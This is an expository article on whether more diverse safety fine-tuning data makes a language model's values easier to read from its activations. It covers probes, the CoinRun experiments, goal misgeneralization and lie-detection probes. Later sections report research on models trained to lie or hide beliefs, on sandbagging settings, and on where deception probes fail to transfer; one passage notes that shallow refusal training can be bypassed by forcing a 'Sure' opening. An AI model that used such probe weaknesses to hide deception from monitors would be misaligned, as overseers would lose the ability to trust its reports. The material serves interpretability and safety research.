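# Should safety fine-tuning data be diversified to make a model's values more legible?

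## Safety fine-tuning and reading values inside a model

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a pretrained language model behave safely. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives it wide knowledge but little tendency to refuse anything. Developers then add examples or rewards that favour safe behaviour, such as refusing a request for a weapon. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model has learned, including its values, from the numbers inside it. A value here is a disposition that guides a model's choices across many situations, whether or not the model experiences anything. A value is legible when an outsider can identify it and use it to predict what the model will do. Some researchers expect values to become more legible when the safety examples are more diverse.

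Suppose a developer collects a thousand harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal that begins "I'm sorry", and trains a model until it refuses them all. The model may have learned to recognise harm and decline to assist with it. It may have learned to refuse whenever certain topics or words appear. Or it may have learned only to open with "I'm sorry", and the rest follows because text that starts that way usually continues as a refusal. All three would produce the same replies to the thousand training requests.

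The training process has no mechanism for selecting the lesson the developer intended. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the error signal, which changes a model only in ways that reduce its error. If two internal features reduce the error equally, training does not favor either one. This problem is called underspecification.

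Finding out whether a model has learned to recognize harm or only surface cues requires testing it on requests unlike those in its training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares "How do I blow up a house?" with "How do I blow up a balloon?" A model that has learned about harm should refuse the first and answer the second. A model that reacts to "blow up" will refuse both, and developers call its refusal of the balloon question a false refusal. Harmless-sounding phrases can also become cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a request for help with a fake testimonial video, where training pairs refusal with "Can you help me" and "create a video" as well as with the fraud. The paper calls such harmless cues refusal triggers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes another shortcut, in which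 training changes little besides the first few words of a reply. Anyone who could make such a model start with "Sure" instead of a refusal would probably get the rest of the answer too.

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Milton Rokeach in treating values as standards that guide action. It formally defines a value as a function that takes a described situation with two possible actions and returns one of them. Two values conflict only in situations where they return different actions. Under this definition, the three lessons do not conflict in any of the thousand training requests, but they do in the balloon question.

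### How safety fine-tuning works

Developers train on demonstrations, on preference pairs and by reinforcement learning, often in that order.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with the reply the developer wants. For "How do I blow up a house?" the reply might be "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Destroying a building could kill people, and it is a serious crime." *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model was trained on, describes supervised fine-tuning as next-token prediction on prompts and responses. A token is a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to each token of the wanted reply, given everything before it, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.99 adds 0.01.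 Training adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that govern its computations, to reduce the loss. If a thousand replies start with the same words, the loss on those words can fall to almost zero regardless of which cue in the prompts the model has learned to associate with them.

Often another model writes the demonstrations. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave a reasoning model each prompt along with the company's written safety policy and recorded its reasoning and answer. They filtered out unsafe answers and trained a new model on the rest without the policy in the prompts, so that it had to produce the same behaviour without being shown the policy.

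A preference pair has one prompt and two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the house question, the chosen reply could be the refusal above and the rejected reply a set of instructions. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains on such pairs without a separate model to score replies. It raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, so what the model can learn depends on how the two differ. The difference may be something other than safety. In *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model family and its training data, the developers of the reasoning model took every chosen reply from a large model and every rejected reply from a much smaller, weaker one, including for the safety prompts.

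In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies only the prompt, and a scoring system rates the model's reply. Yuan and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), then multiply the two scores to get the reward, *r* = *h* × *s*. Detailed instructions for blowing up a house might score *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" is safe but not very helpful, so its reward might be 0.2, while a refusal that explains why and suggests a licensed demolition firm might get 0.8.

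Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard formula for where such training ends if it reaches its optimum:

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β)

The new probability of reply *y* to prompt *x* is the old probability times a factor that grows with the reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose the model starts by giving instructions 60% of the time, a bare refusal 30% and a refusal with alternatives 10%. With the rewards above and β = 0.2, the factors are 1, 2.7 and 54.6, and the probabilities become about 9%, 12% and 79%.

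But Bhalla and colleagues point out that the reward compresses many properties of a reply into a single number. If replies that apologise also score higher, the formula makes apologies more likely too. The ambiguity of the thousand refusals can then return even when nobody writes a stock phrase into the data.

Safety examples can be a small part of fine-tuning data. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, three safety collections supply about 90,000 of 2.27 million demonstrations, or 4%. The preference stage has about 12,000 safety prompts out of 200,000. The reinforcement-learning stage has roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate safety category.

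### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which does one round of computation and passes the result on. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In current models this list usually has thousands of entries, and one can think of it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

An invented example with two dimensions shows how researchers read such points. The first number rises with harmful intent and the second with violent wording, although single numbers in a real model seldom have such clear meanings. A researcher who wants to detect harmful requests starts with two harmful ones, about blowing up a house and shooting someone, and two harmless ones, about boiling an egg and pruning a rose. The harmful activations are (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). The harmless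 ones are (0, 1) and (2, 1), which average (1, 1).

Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (4, 4). This is a direction, meaning a line in the space of activations along which a concept varies. Here the concept is supposedly harm. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) uses the same subtraction to define directions for pairs such as valid and invalid.

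To score a new request, the researcher projects its activation onto the direction by multiplying the first numbers together, multiplying the second numbers together, and adding the results. According to *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), the further a point lies along the direction, the more strongly it exhibits the concept. The researcher then classifies the request by comparing its score with a cut-off, which *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) places at the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint here is (3, 3), which scores 24, so the rule labels an activation (*a*, *b*) "harmful" when 4*a* + 4*b* − 24 is positive. This rule is a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations. Fel and colleagues write the general form as *g*(*z*) = ⟨*z*, *v*⟩ + *b*, where *z* is the activation, *v* is the direction and *b* is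 now a constant (−24 in this example).

Suppose the researcher instead chooses harmless examples that resemble the harmful requests: blowing up a balloon, at (1, 6), and shooting a good photo, at (1, 4). Their average is (1, 5), the direction becomes (4, 0), and the rule becomes 4*a* − 12.

| Request | Activation | Probe fitted with plain harmless requests | Probe fitted with look-alike harmless requests |
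|---|---|---|---|
| Blow up a house | (4, 6) | 16 | 4 |
| Shoot someone | (6, 4) | 16 | 12 |
| Boil an egg | (0, 1) | −20 | −12 |
| Prune a rose | (2, 1) | −12 | −4 |
| Blow up a balloon | (1, 6) | 4 | −8 |
| Shoot a good photo | (1, 4) | −4 | −8 |
| Make counterfeit money | (4, 1) | −4 | 4 |

The probe fitted on plain contrasts classifies its own four examples correctly, but it flags the balloon and misses the counterfeiting. Its examples never separated harm from violent wording, so its direction mixes the two. The probe fitted on look-alike contrasts gets all seven right. Both columns use the same model and the same activations, so a disappointing probe may reflect the examples the researcher fitted it on rather than those the developer trained the model on. Anyone making a claim about "diverse data" therefore has to specify which examples they mean.

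The balloon and the counterfeiting request serve as a small held-out test because they are unlike the cases used in fitting. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes similar tests at Google DeepMind, on probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes of this type now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The researchers fit their probes on activations from a middle layer of the model and test them only on data that differ in kind from the fitting data, such as much longer prompts.

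Even an accurate probe shows only that an activation contains some information. Fel and colleagues distinguish this from reliance, which is whether the model's output depends on that information. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender but not use it in its decision. Similarly, a model may represent a request as harmful without refusing for that reason. Researchers therefore also alter activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

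### Four ways to broaden a dataset

The examples in a narrow dataset share a topic, format or phrasing, while those in a broad dataset vary. A dataset can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. For example, a thousand refusals that all begin "I'm sorry" are narrow in phrasing, but the requests they answer may cover many kinds of crime.

The easiest change is to vary the wording of the responses. Kim and Kim split a refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and the reason that follows. For one of their datasets, they wrote 15 versions of the statement, some formal, some curt, some sympathetic, and left the reasons unchanged.

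Developers can also vary the situations. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, replace the dangerous words of a harmful request with labelled blanks, translate the rest, and fill the blanks again, sometimes with people, groups or events from the relevant culture. Filling the same blanks with harmless words produces a matching request that a model should answer. Developers can change the setting as well as the topic. At Anthropic, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, added descriptions of software tools and more varied background instructions to plain-chat training conversations. They left the user's request unchanged, and the tools were of no use for it.

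Safety fine-tuning data can also include reasons and descriptions of character. When the model refuses a request, it can say in a sentence what is wrong with that particular request. Reasons can also be the main content of an example. Kutasov and colleagues built a dataset in which users ask for advice on their own ethical dilemmas and the model explains how it would weigh them. They also used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated articles and stories instead of example conversations. Some of the documents discuss the principles that Anthropic wants its model Claude to follow, and others are fiction about AI systems that behave well.

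Finally, developers can mix in unrelated data without changing the safety examples. Kim and Kim train on 256 safety examples together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) deliberately give models odd habits to test interpretability methods. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, they compare training on the habit alone with training on a one-to-one mixture of habit and general text. Xue and colleagues write the usual compromise as a weighted sum, α × (loss on harmful requests with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests with answers). At α = 1, the model trains only on refusals. Developers can also choose how unrelated the harmless requests are. A request to create an honest video is much more similar to the fake testimonial than a request for a poem is.

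These four changes need not have the same effect, because each removes a different regularity from the data. Wording the apology in fifteen ways breaks the link between refusal and one fixed phrase, but a model can still learn to use all fifteen in response to the words "blow up". Adding questions about blowing up balloons, with helpful answers, breaks the link between refusal and "blow up" but leaves the stock apology intact. Including a specific reason in each refusal trains the model to predict text that depends on the content of the request. Adding unrelated data leaves the patterns within the safety examples unchanged, but it penalises any change to the model that makes it refuse everything or shifts its behaviour in the same way on every input.

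### The claim

The argument for diversifying safety data is that narrow data give a model shallow, brittle or unreadable values, while broader data give it general values that a probe can find.

"Shallow", "brittle" and "unreadable" name different faults, and a model can have one without the others. A value is shallow if it amounts to little more than a surface habit, such as an opening phrase. It is brittle if it fails when the topic, language or setting changes, and unreadable if no available method can identify it from the model's internals. A habit of saying "I'm sorry" is very shallow, but it might leave a trace in the activations that any probe would detect. A model might also behave well in every setting anyone has tried, even though no single direction in its activations accounts for that behavior.

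Pretraining texts contain many discussions of crime and injury, so a probe may find a direction for harm in a model that has had no safety training. If it does, finding the same direction after fine-tuning on broad safety data would not be evidence that the breadth of the data created it.

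## Why varied training might produce readable features

One argument that varied training might make a model easier to read comes from research on a video game. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues studied a neural network that played the game and proposed the diversity hypothesis. It concerns features, which are properties of the input that a network's activations encode, such as a coin being on the screen. The hypothesis is that people can usually interpret a network's features at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data vary enough at that level. In a video game, patches of colour are at a low level of abstraction, objects such as coins and enemies are at a higher one, and the rules of play are at a higher one still.

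The argument for the "only if" half is that a network trained on few distinct situations can memorise what to do in each, so training doesn't push it to develop features that mean roughly the same thing across many inputs. A person can interpret a feature only if its meaning is that consistent.

The "if" half is the claim that varied training produces readable features. With enough variety, memorising stops working and the network needs features that carry over to new situations. Hilton and colleagues claimed only that this half holds very often, on the grounds that a lack of diversity is usually what stops a network from generalising. They allowed for exceptions because a feature must also be useful for the task. A network that can ignore background scenery may never develop a clear feature for it, however much the scenery varies.

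### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the far right. Software generates each level's layout at random. Hilton and colleagues trained their agent, the network that controls the player, by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for reaching the coin. The network output probabilities for the next action and an estimate of the chance of completing the level. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this estimate a value function, but it forecasts reward and is unrelated to values in the sense of dispositions.

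To find features, the researchers calculated how much each activation in a middle layer added to or subtracted from the success estimate. They then compressed these contributions into a few directions and looked at the game images that activated each direction most. One direction responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

The researchers also checked whether the agent relied on what they had found. When they edited the weights to remove the buzzsaw direction, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other kinds of failure hardly changed. Making buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent raised the share to 32.2%, so the agent must also have had ways of detecting buzzsaws that they had not found.

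The test of diversity used agents trained on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two training runs for each size. Two researchers independently scored eight features of every agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the success estimate made sense.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable (average) | Range of the four scores |
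|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The 20% figure at 100 levels depends heavily on one score of 52.5%; the other three were 15% or lower. The apparent dip after 100 levels is therefore probably noise. The rise from 1,000 levels onwards is much larger than the disagreement between raters. Readability also improved later than performance. As the number of training levels increased from 100 to 1,000, agents completed 11 percentage points more of the unseen levels, but their features were no easier to read. All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels, so training performance alone would not have distinguished them.

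The agent trained on 100 levels seems to have memorised how much time remained in each level. Its success estimate rose smoothly as it played, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

One weakness Hilton and colleagues listed is that the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, because memorisation made the graph of its success estimate smoother. Another is that the raters stopped scoring once the trend looked clear, which biases the result towards that trend. Hilton and colleagues described the results as illustrative and the hypothesis as "highly unproven".

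Some of their other observations bear on the part about levels of abstraction. Nearly all the readable features were in the layer that located objects, and CoinRun randomises how objects are arranged. The features for colours and rules were hard to read, and the game has only a small set of images and a few simple rules. But when the researchers added variety by retraining an agent on randomly generated artwork, a standard method for visualising features still produced only clouds of colour. They suspected that the agent could still rely on small patterns of pixels, in which case the extra variety had not forced it to learn what the objects looked like.

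### When the coin never moves

Although the layouts were random, the coin was always at the end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels and then placed the coin elsewhere. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues something other than the goal its developers intended. They also tested the agent that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way.

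Many of that agent's object features were readable, and on ordinary levels its coin feature raised its estimate of success. An observer would reasonably have concluded that the agent was trying to get coins, and would have predicted its behaviour wrongly once the coin moved. Inspecting the features showed which objects the agent recognised, but did not reveal a goal that predicted its behaviour in a new setting.

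Reading the success estimate more carefully would not have revealed the goal the agent acted on. Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared the estimate with and without a visible coin. The coin made no discernible difference, but being near the end of the level raised the estimate a great deal, which suggests a goal of reaching the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through it all 114 times that it got there. The part of the network that chose actions had learned something like "move right", and the part that forecast success had learned something like "reach the wall".

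Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned part of the team's interpretability work. The team had used his tools on levels with moved coins and found no feature that detected coins independently of their surroundings. Hilton pointed out that these levels came from a slightly different version of the game than the one his agent had trained on. The team had also used the new levels both to choose which directions to inspect and to measure their contributions, so a coin direction might have survived but contributed too weakly for the method to select it. He suggested choosing directions on the original levels and measuring them on the new ones.

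When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten training runs in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. Agents needed more variation in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to reach a piece of cheese in the top right corner and then widened the area where it could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large.

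The 100,000 levels were diverse enough to make the agent skilful and its object features readable, but none of them separated the coin from the end wall. Langosco and colleagues write that "diversity of a different sort is needed". Safety data and safety training environments likewise have to vary in ways that separate the intended value from whatever could substitute for it.

### Two cues that always agree

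More data of the same kind cannot separate a value from its substitute, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model scores each request as *w*₁*h* + *w*₂*v*, where *h* is 1 for a harmful request and 0 otherwise, and *v* is 1 for violent wording and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the score towards 1 for requests the model should refuse and towards 0 for those it should answer.

The dataset contains requests like "How do I blow up a house?" (*h* = 1, *v* = 1, refuse) and "How do I boil an egg?" (*h* = 0, *v* = 0, answer). The egg question scores 0 whatever the weights are. The house question requires *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy. With (1, 0) the model relies on harm, with (0, 1) on wording, and with (½, ½) on both. These models give the balloon question from earlier (*h* = 0, *v* = 1) scores of 0, 1 and ½, respectively. A million more questions like the house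 and egg ones would not narrow down the weights. Adding a single balloon question with a helpful answer requires *w*₂ = 0, and therefore *w*₁ = 1.

Real data contain errors, so one example is rarely enough, but only examples in which the cues disagree help determine how much weight each cue gets. A dataset of 1,000 requests in which the cues disagree 2% of the time has 20 such examples, which is more than a dataset of a million requests in which they always agree. This fits the finding that moving the coin in 2% of levels had such a large effect.

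In an example from Shah and colleagues, a traveller prefers flights that are cheap, non-stop and in the daytime. An assistant sees two of her bookings, and each time she took the only non-stop flight on offer. Her choices fit her real preferences, but they would fit equally well if she liked expensive night flights but cared more about avoiding stops.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a more general version. They consider data from several environments, meaning settings in which the misleading cues may be related to the correct answer in different ways. Their measure of diversity, γ, is the size of those differences. If the misleading cues behave identically in every environment, no quantity of data can identify the reliable ones. Otherwise, under the paper's assumptions, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional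 to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E*γ²),

where *d* is the total number of dimensions in the data, *k* the number of reliable ones and *E* the number of environments. Halving γ therefore quadruples the number of examples needed.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by having an algorithm pick out the reliable cues in synthetic data, typically with 4 environments and 20 cues, 4 of them reliable. Raising diversity (γ) from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 20%, the average for picking four cues at random, to 100%. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 70% to 100%. Diversity produced the larger gain, but the two comparisons started from different points, and the second could gain at most 30 percentage points. The results therefore don't show how many more examples would match a given increase in diversity.

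The paper also tested image classifiers on handwritten digits whose colour was a misleading cue. Under ordinary training with 2,000 images in each case, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased accuracy on the lowest-scoring group of images from 54% to 76%.

A high γ can still leave some misleading cues untouched, because one cue may vary a lot while another never does. One of the paper's guarantees therefore requires more environments than misleading dimensions, which means at least 17 environments for 16 such dimensions. The synthetic tests succeeded with four environments, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theory also assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data, and language models do not satisfy these assumptions. It covers whether a learner can find the right cue, but not whether an outsider could then read that cue from the learner's activations.

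### Later tests of the hypothesis

No known study has repeated the CoinRun experiment on full-sized language models, which would mean training otherwise identical models on increasingly broad data and scoring how readable their features become. The closest tests use small networks or measure a particular kind of readability.

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 mathematical tasks, then fitted linear probes to predict properties that the training had left out. They scored the probes by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. For tasks about whole numbers, such as addition and sorting out digits, the score rose steadily from 0.200 with one task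 to 0.371 with sixteen. For tasks about permutations, or orderings of a list, it rose from 0.207 with one task to 0.308 with eight, then fell slightly to 0.301 with sixteen.

An untrained network with random weights scored 0.215 on the permutation properties, so training on one task had made them no more readable, and the best result was less than 0.1 higher. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains that if a network is wide enough, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying quantity, even from random features. Meng and colleagues also found no such trend in a simpler type of network. They kept the length of training fixed, so each added task left fewer examples for the others. Readable information also did not guarantee correct behaviour. On unseen permutation tasks, the sixteen-task transformer was right 16.7% of the time, about half as often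 as a rule that always gives the most common answer.

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) avoided the problem of unequal exposure. They invented 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, and inserted them into ten templates that served as surrounding text. Every fact appeared about equally often, but in only one template in the narrowest training and in nine in the broadest. To test the features, they froze each small language model except for its last layer, which turns activations into predicted tokens, and retrained that layer from scratch, much like fitting a probe. With features from narrow training, retraining the layer on varied data barely improved performance on new combinations of facts and templates, but with features from broad training, retraining it even on narrow data gave perfect results.

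The kind of variety mattered here too. Narrow training only delayed recall in new templates when facts always occupied the same positions in the text, but it caused severe failures when the positions differed between templates and the surrounding text followed the same statistics. Models with the most varied data learned the facts more slowly and needed longer training to overtake the others. The good features were also fragile, since performance fell when Behnia and colleagues unfroze a broadly trained model and continued training it on narrow data. This sequence resembles narrow fine-tuning after broad pretraining, although the model was tiny and the facts were meaningless.

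Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found a similar effect of rewording in an earlier study, *Physics of Language Models*, which trained models on synthetic biographies. A linear probe could read a person's attributes from the activations at their name only if pretraining had included rewritten or reordered versions of the biography. Without them, the model could memorise the text but still had trouble answering questions about the facts, even after later fine-tuning on instructions. This is evidence that varied wording makes facts more readable, and it may not carry over to values.

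Evidence on the "only if" half is mixed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) supports the reasoning behind it, finding that more diverse training consistently moved transformers from memorising to generalising across several kinds of task. But a network that memorises can still be readable. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by between 8 and 1,024 different sets of rules. Some models memorised and others generalised, and the researchers could identify both kinds from clearly interpretable patterns in how the models used earlier tokens. Narrow training can therefore produce a readable model, at least when the task is simple enough and researchers have the right tool.

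Even where varied training produces clean features, later training may not build on them. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, found that models trained on different combinations of tasks developed similar internal maps of the same artificial world. When Park then fine-tuned models to add new places to that world, some tasks caused the models to store those places separately from the existing map. Developers therefore cannot assume that safety fine-tuning will build on the readable concepts a broadly pretrained model already has.

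## Deciding what counts as legible and testing for it

Researchers have at least five ways to test whether a value is legible. They can fit a probe and try it on held-out cases, or alter a direction in the activations and check whether behaviour changes as they predicted. They can compare the model before and after training and ask an auditor what the training taught. They can ask the model about its values and compare its answers with its behaviour. They can also check whether knowing about the value helps an outsider predict the model's choices in new situations. A model may pass one test and fail another, so researchers who claim a value is legible have to say which test they used.

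### Finding the value with a probe

The simplest kind of probe uses the difference between two averages, as in the earlier balloon example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, write this difference in means as

*r* = (1/|*H*|) Σ *x*(*t*) − (1/|*S*|) Σ *x*(*t*)

The first sum is over the set *H* of harmful requests and the second is over the set *S* of harmless ones. |*H*| and |*S*| are the sizes of the sets, and *x*(*t*) is the activation for request *t*. The probe scores a new activation *x* as ⟨*r*, *x*⟩ − *c*, and a positive score means "harmful". Other linear probes, such as logistic regression, adjust the direction *r* and the cut-off *c* to fit the labelled examples as well as possible.

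Such a probe can score well by detecting the topic. Suppose the first number in an activation rises with harmful intent and the second rises when the request is about weapons. The harmful examples are all about weapons, with activations (2, 10) and (4, 8), and the harmless ones are all about cooking, with activations (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (3, 9) and (1, 1), so *r* = (2, 8), and a cut-off at the midpoint gives *c* = 44.

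| New request | Harmful? | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a grenade | Yes | (3, 8) | 26 | Harmful |
| Roast a chicken | No | (1, 2) | −26 | Harmless |
| Forge a cheque | Yes | (4, 1) | −28 | Harmless (wrong) |
| Open a savings account | No | (0, 1) | −36 | Harmless |
| Find out who invented gunpowder | No | (0, 9) | 28 | Harmful (wrong) |

A researcher who tested only the first two requests would report 100% accuracy, but the probe gets only one of the other three right. The model in this example does represent harm, but the probe gave topic four times as much weight as harm because topic separated the fitting examples much more widely.

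Most studies report either balanced accuracy or AUROC. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful cases that the probe flags and the share of harmless cases that it lets through. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 on both, and a perfect probe scores 1. On the last three requests, the probe flags no harmful cases and lets through half the harmless ones, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25. The forged cheque scores higher than the savings account but not the gunpowder question, so the AUROC is 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a probe can rank cases well and still label them badly.

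Real probes make similar mistakes. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, fitted probes for harmful requests that were more than 98% accurate on familiar data. The probes flagged 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar collections. The researchers then wrote harmless requests with the same structure as harmful ones, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these as harmless. When the researchers also reworded the harmless versions, the figure rose to at least 83%. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to the model, scored 84% to 100% on the familiar data.

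Passing this test shows that the activations contain information about the value in cases like those tested, but not that the model relies on it. Testing on a new topic may not rule out a false pass. In *Rift* (2026), a probe fitted on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but the same kind of prompt template produced the lies in every subject, so the probe may have detected the template.

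### How far probes carry over to new settings

Lying is the best-studied case. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and three colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a cut-off meant to flag 1% of honest ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving corrected a discrepancy in the code that set the cut-off, and the share of deceptive replies caught fell to 73.2%.

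Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then fitted the same kind of probe to models prompted to lie and to models trained to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on the prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained-in ones. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers.

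The score of a second probe, which reads the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. There is some evidence that training caused this drop, because the probe scored 0.85 on models that were given the secret about the user's gender as an instruction. The first probe scored poorly even on those models, so its drop may have more to do with the kind of lie.

These tests also need models that are actually lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. Earlier detectors had performed near chance in many settings on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained-in lies. But Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed their statements were false. A detector that doesn't flag those statements as lies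 may therefore be correct. Cooney and colleagues' own models stated the hidden belief in their written reasoning, so their false statements could be labeled as lies more reliably.

Probes also carry over unevenly between kinds of deception that involve no special training. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, fitted a probe on role-played deception and tested it in two insider trading settings and one deliberate underperformance setting, where it had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61. Probes fitted in those settings reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the information was available, but the first probe had found a direction that didn't carry over.

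*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgements. A probe fitted on any one kind worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Sycophancy may not be a single target, since *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) found two clusters of sycophancy datasets, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them.

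Some lie detectors seem to track whether an answer follows instructions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. They compared the activations for "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with those for "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. On a set of such questions, all but one of the earlier probes had AUROCs below 0.4, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instruction as more truthful.

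### Broad probe data and broad training data

Fitting a probe on broader data can correct its failures. Ying and colleagues fitted one on all their kinds of truth and lying together, and it worked on every kind. Von Klinski and colleagues added fitting examples that included an instruction to give the wrong answer. Their new probe scored 1.00 on the bracket test, where its closest predecessor had scored 0.11. It was also better at detecting falsehoods from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.89.

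But more variety doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues fitted the first of their probes on more varied data, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Variety seems to help when it separates the intended concept from its proxy, as with the coin in CoinRun.

All these improvements came from changing the data used to fit the probe while the model stayed the same, so they provide no evidence that broader safety fine-tuning makes a model's values more legible. Testing that would require a comparison like the CoinRun one, with controls for differences such as dataset size.

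Ying and colleagues' comparison of pretrained Llama models with the chat versions trained from them is evidence that training can change what a probe finds. Probes fitted on four kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The further training had made this kind of lie harder to detect with these probes. But the study compared more training with less, so it doesn't show what broader training data would do.

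### Changing the direction

The second test checks whether the model relies on the direction that a probe found. In ablation, the researcher removes the direction from every activation:

*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*⟨*r̂*, *x*⟩

Here *r̂* is *r* rescaled to length 1. If *r̂* is (1, 0), ablation turns (4, 6) into (0, 6). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado score the result as 1 − (refusal rate after ablation) / (refusal rate before), so a fall from 80% to 8% gives a score of 0.9. In steering, the researcher instead adds a multiple of the direction and measures how much the behaviour changes.

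A pass shows that the direction affects the behaviour, unless any sufficiently large disturbance would have had a similar effect. Researchers therefore also need to test a random direction. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from narrative events labelled "social". A random direction reduced them by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The chosen direction passed this control because it shifted the rate by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

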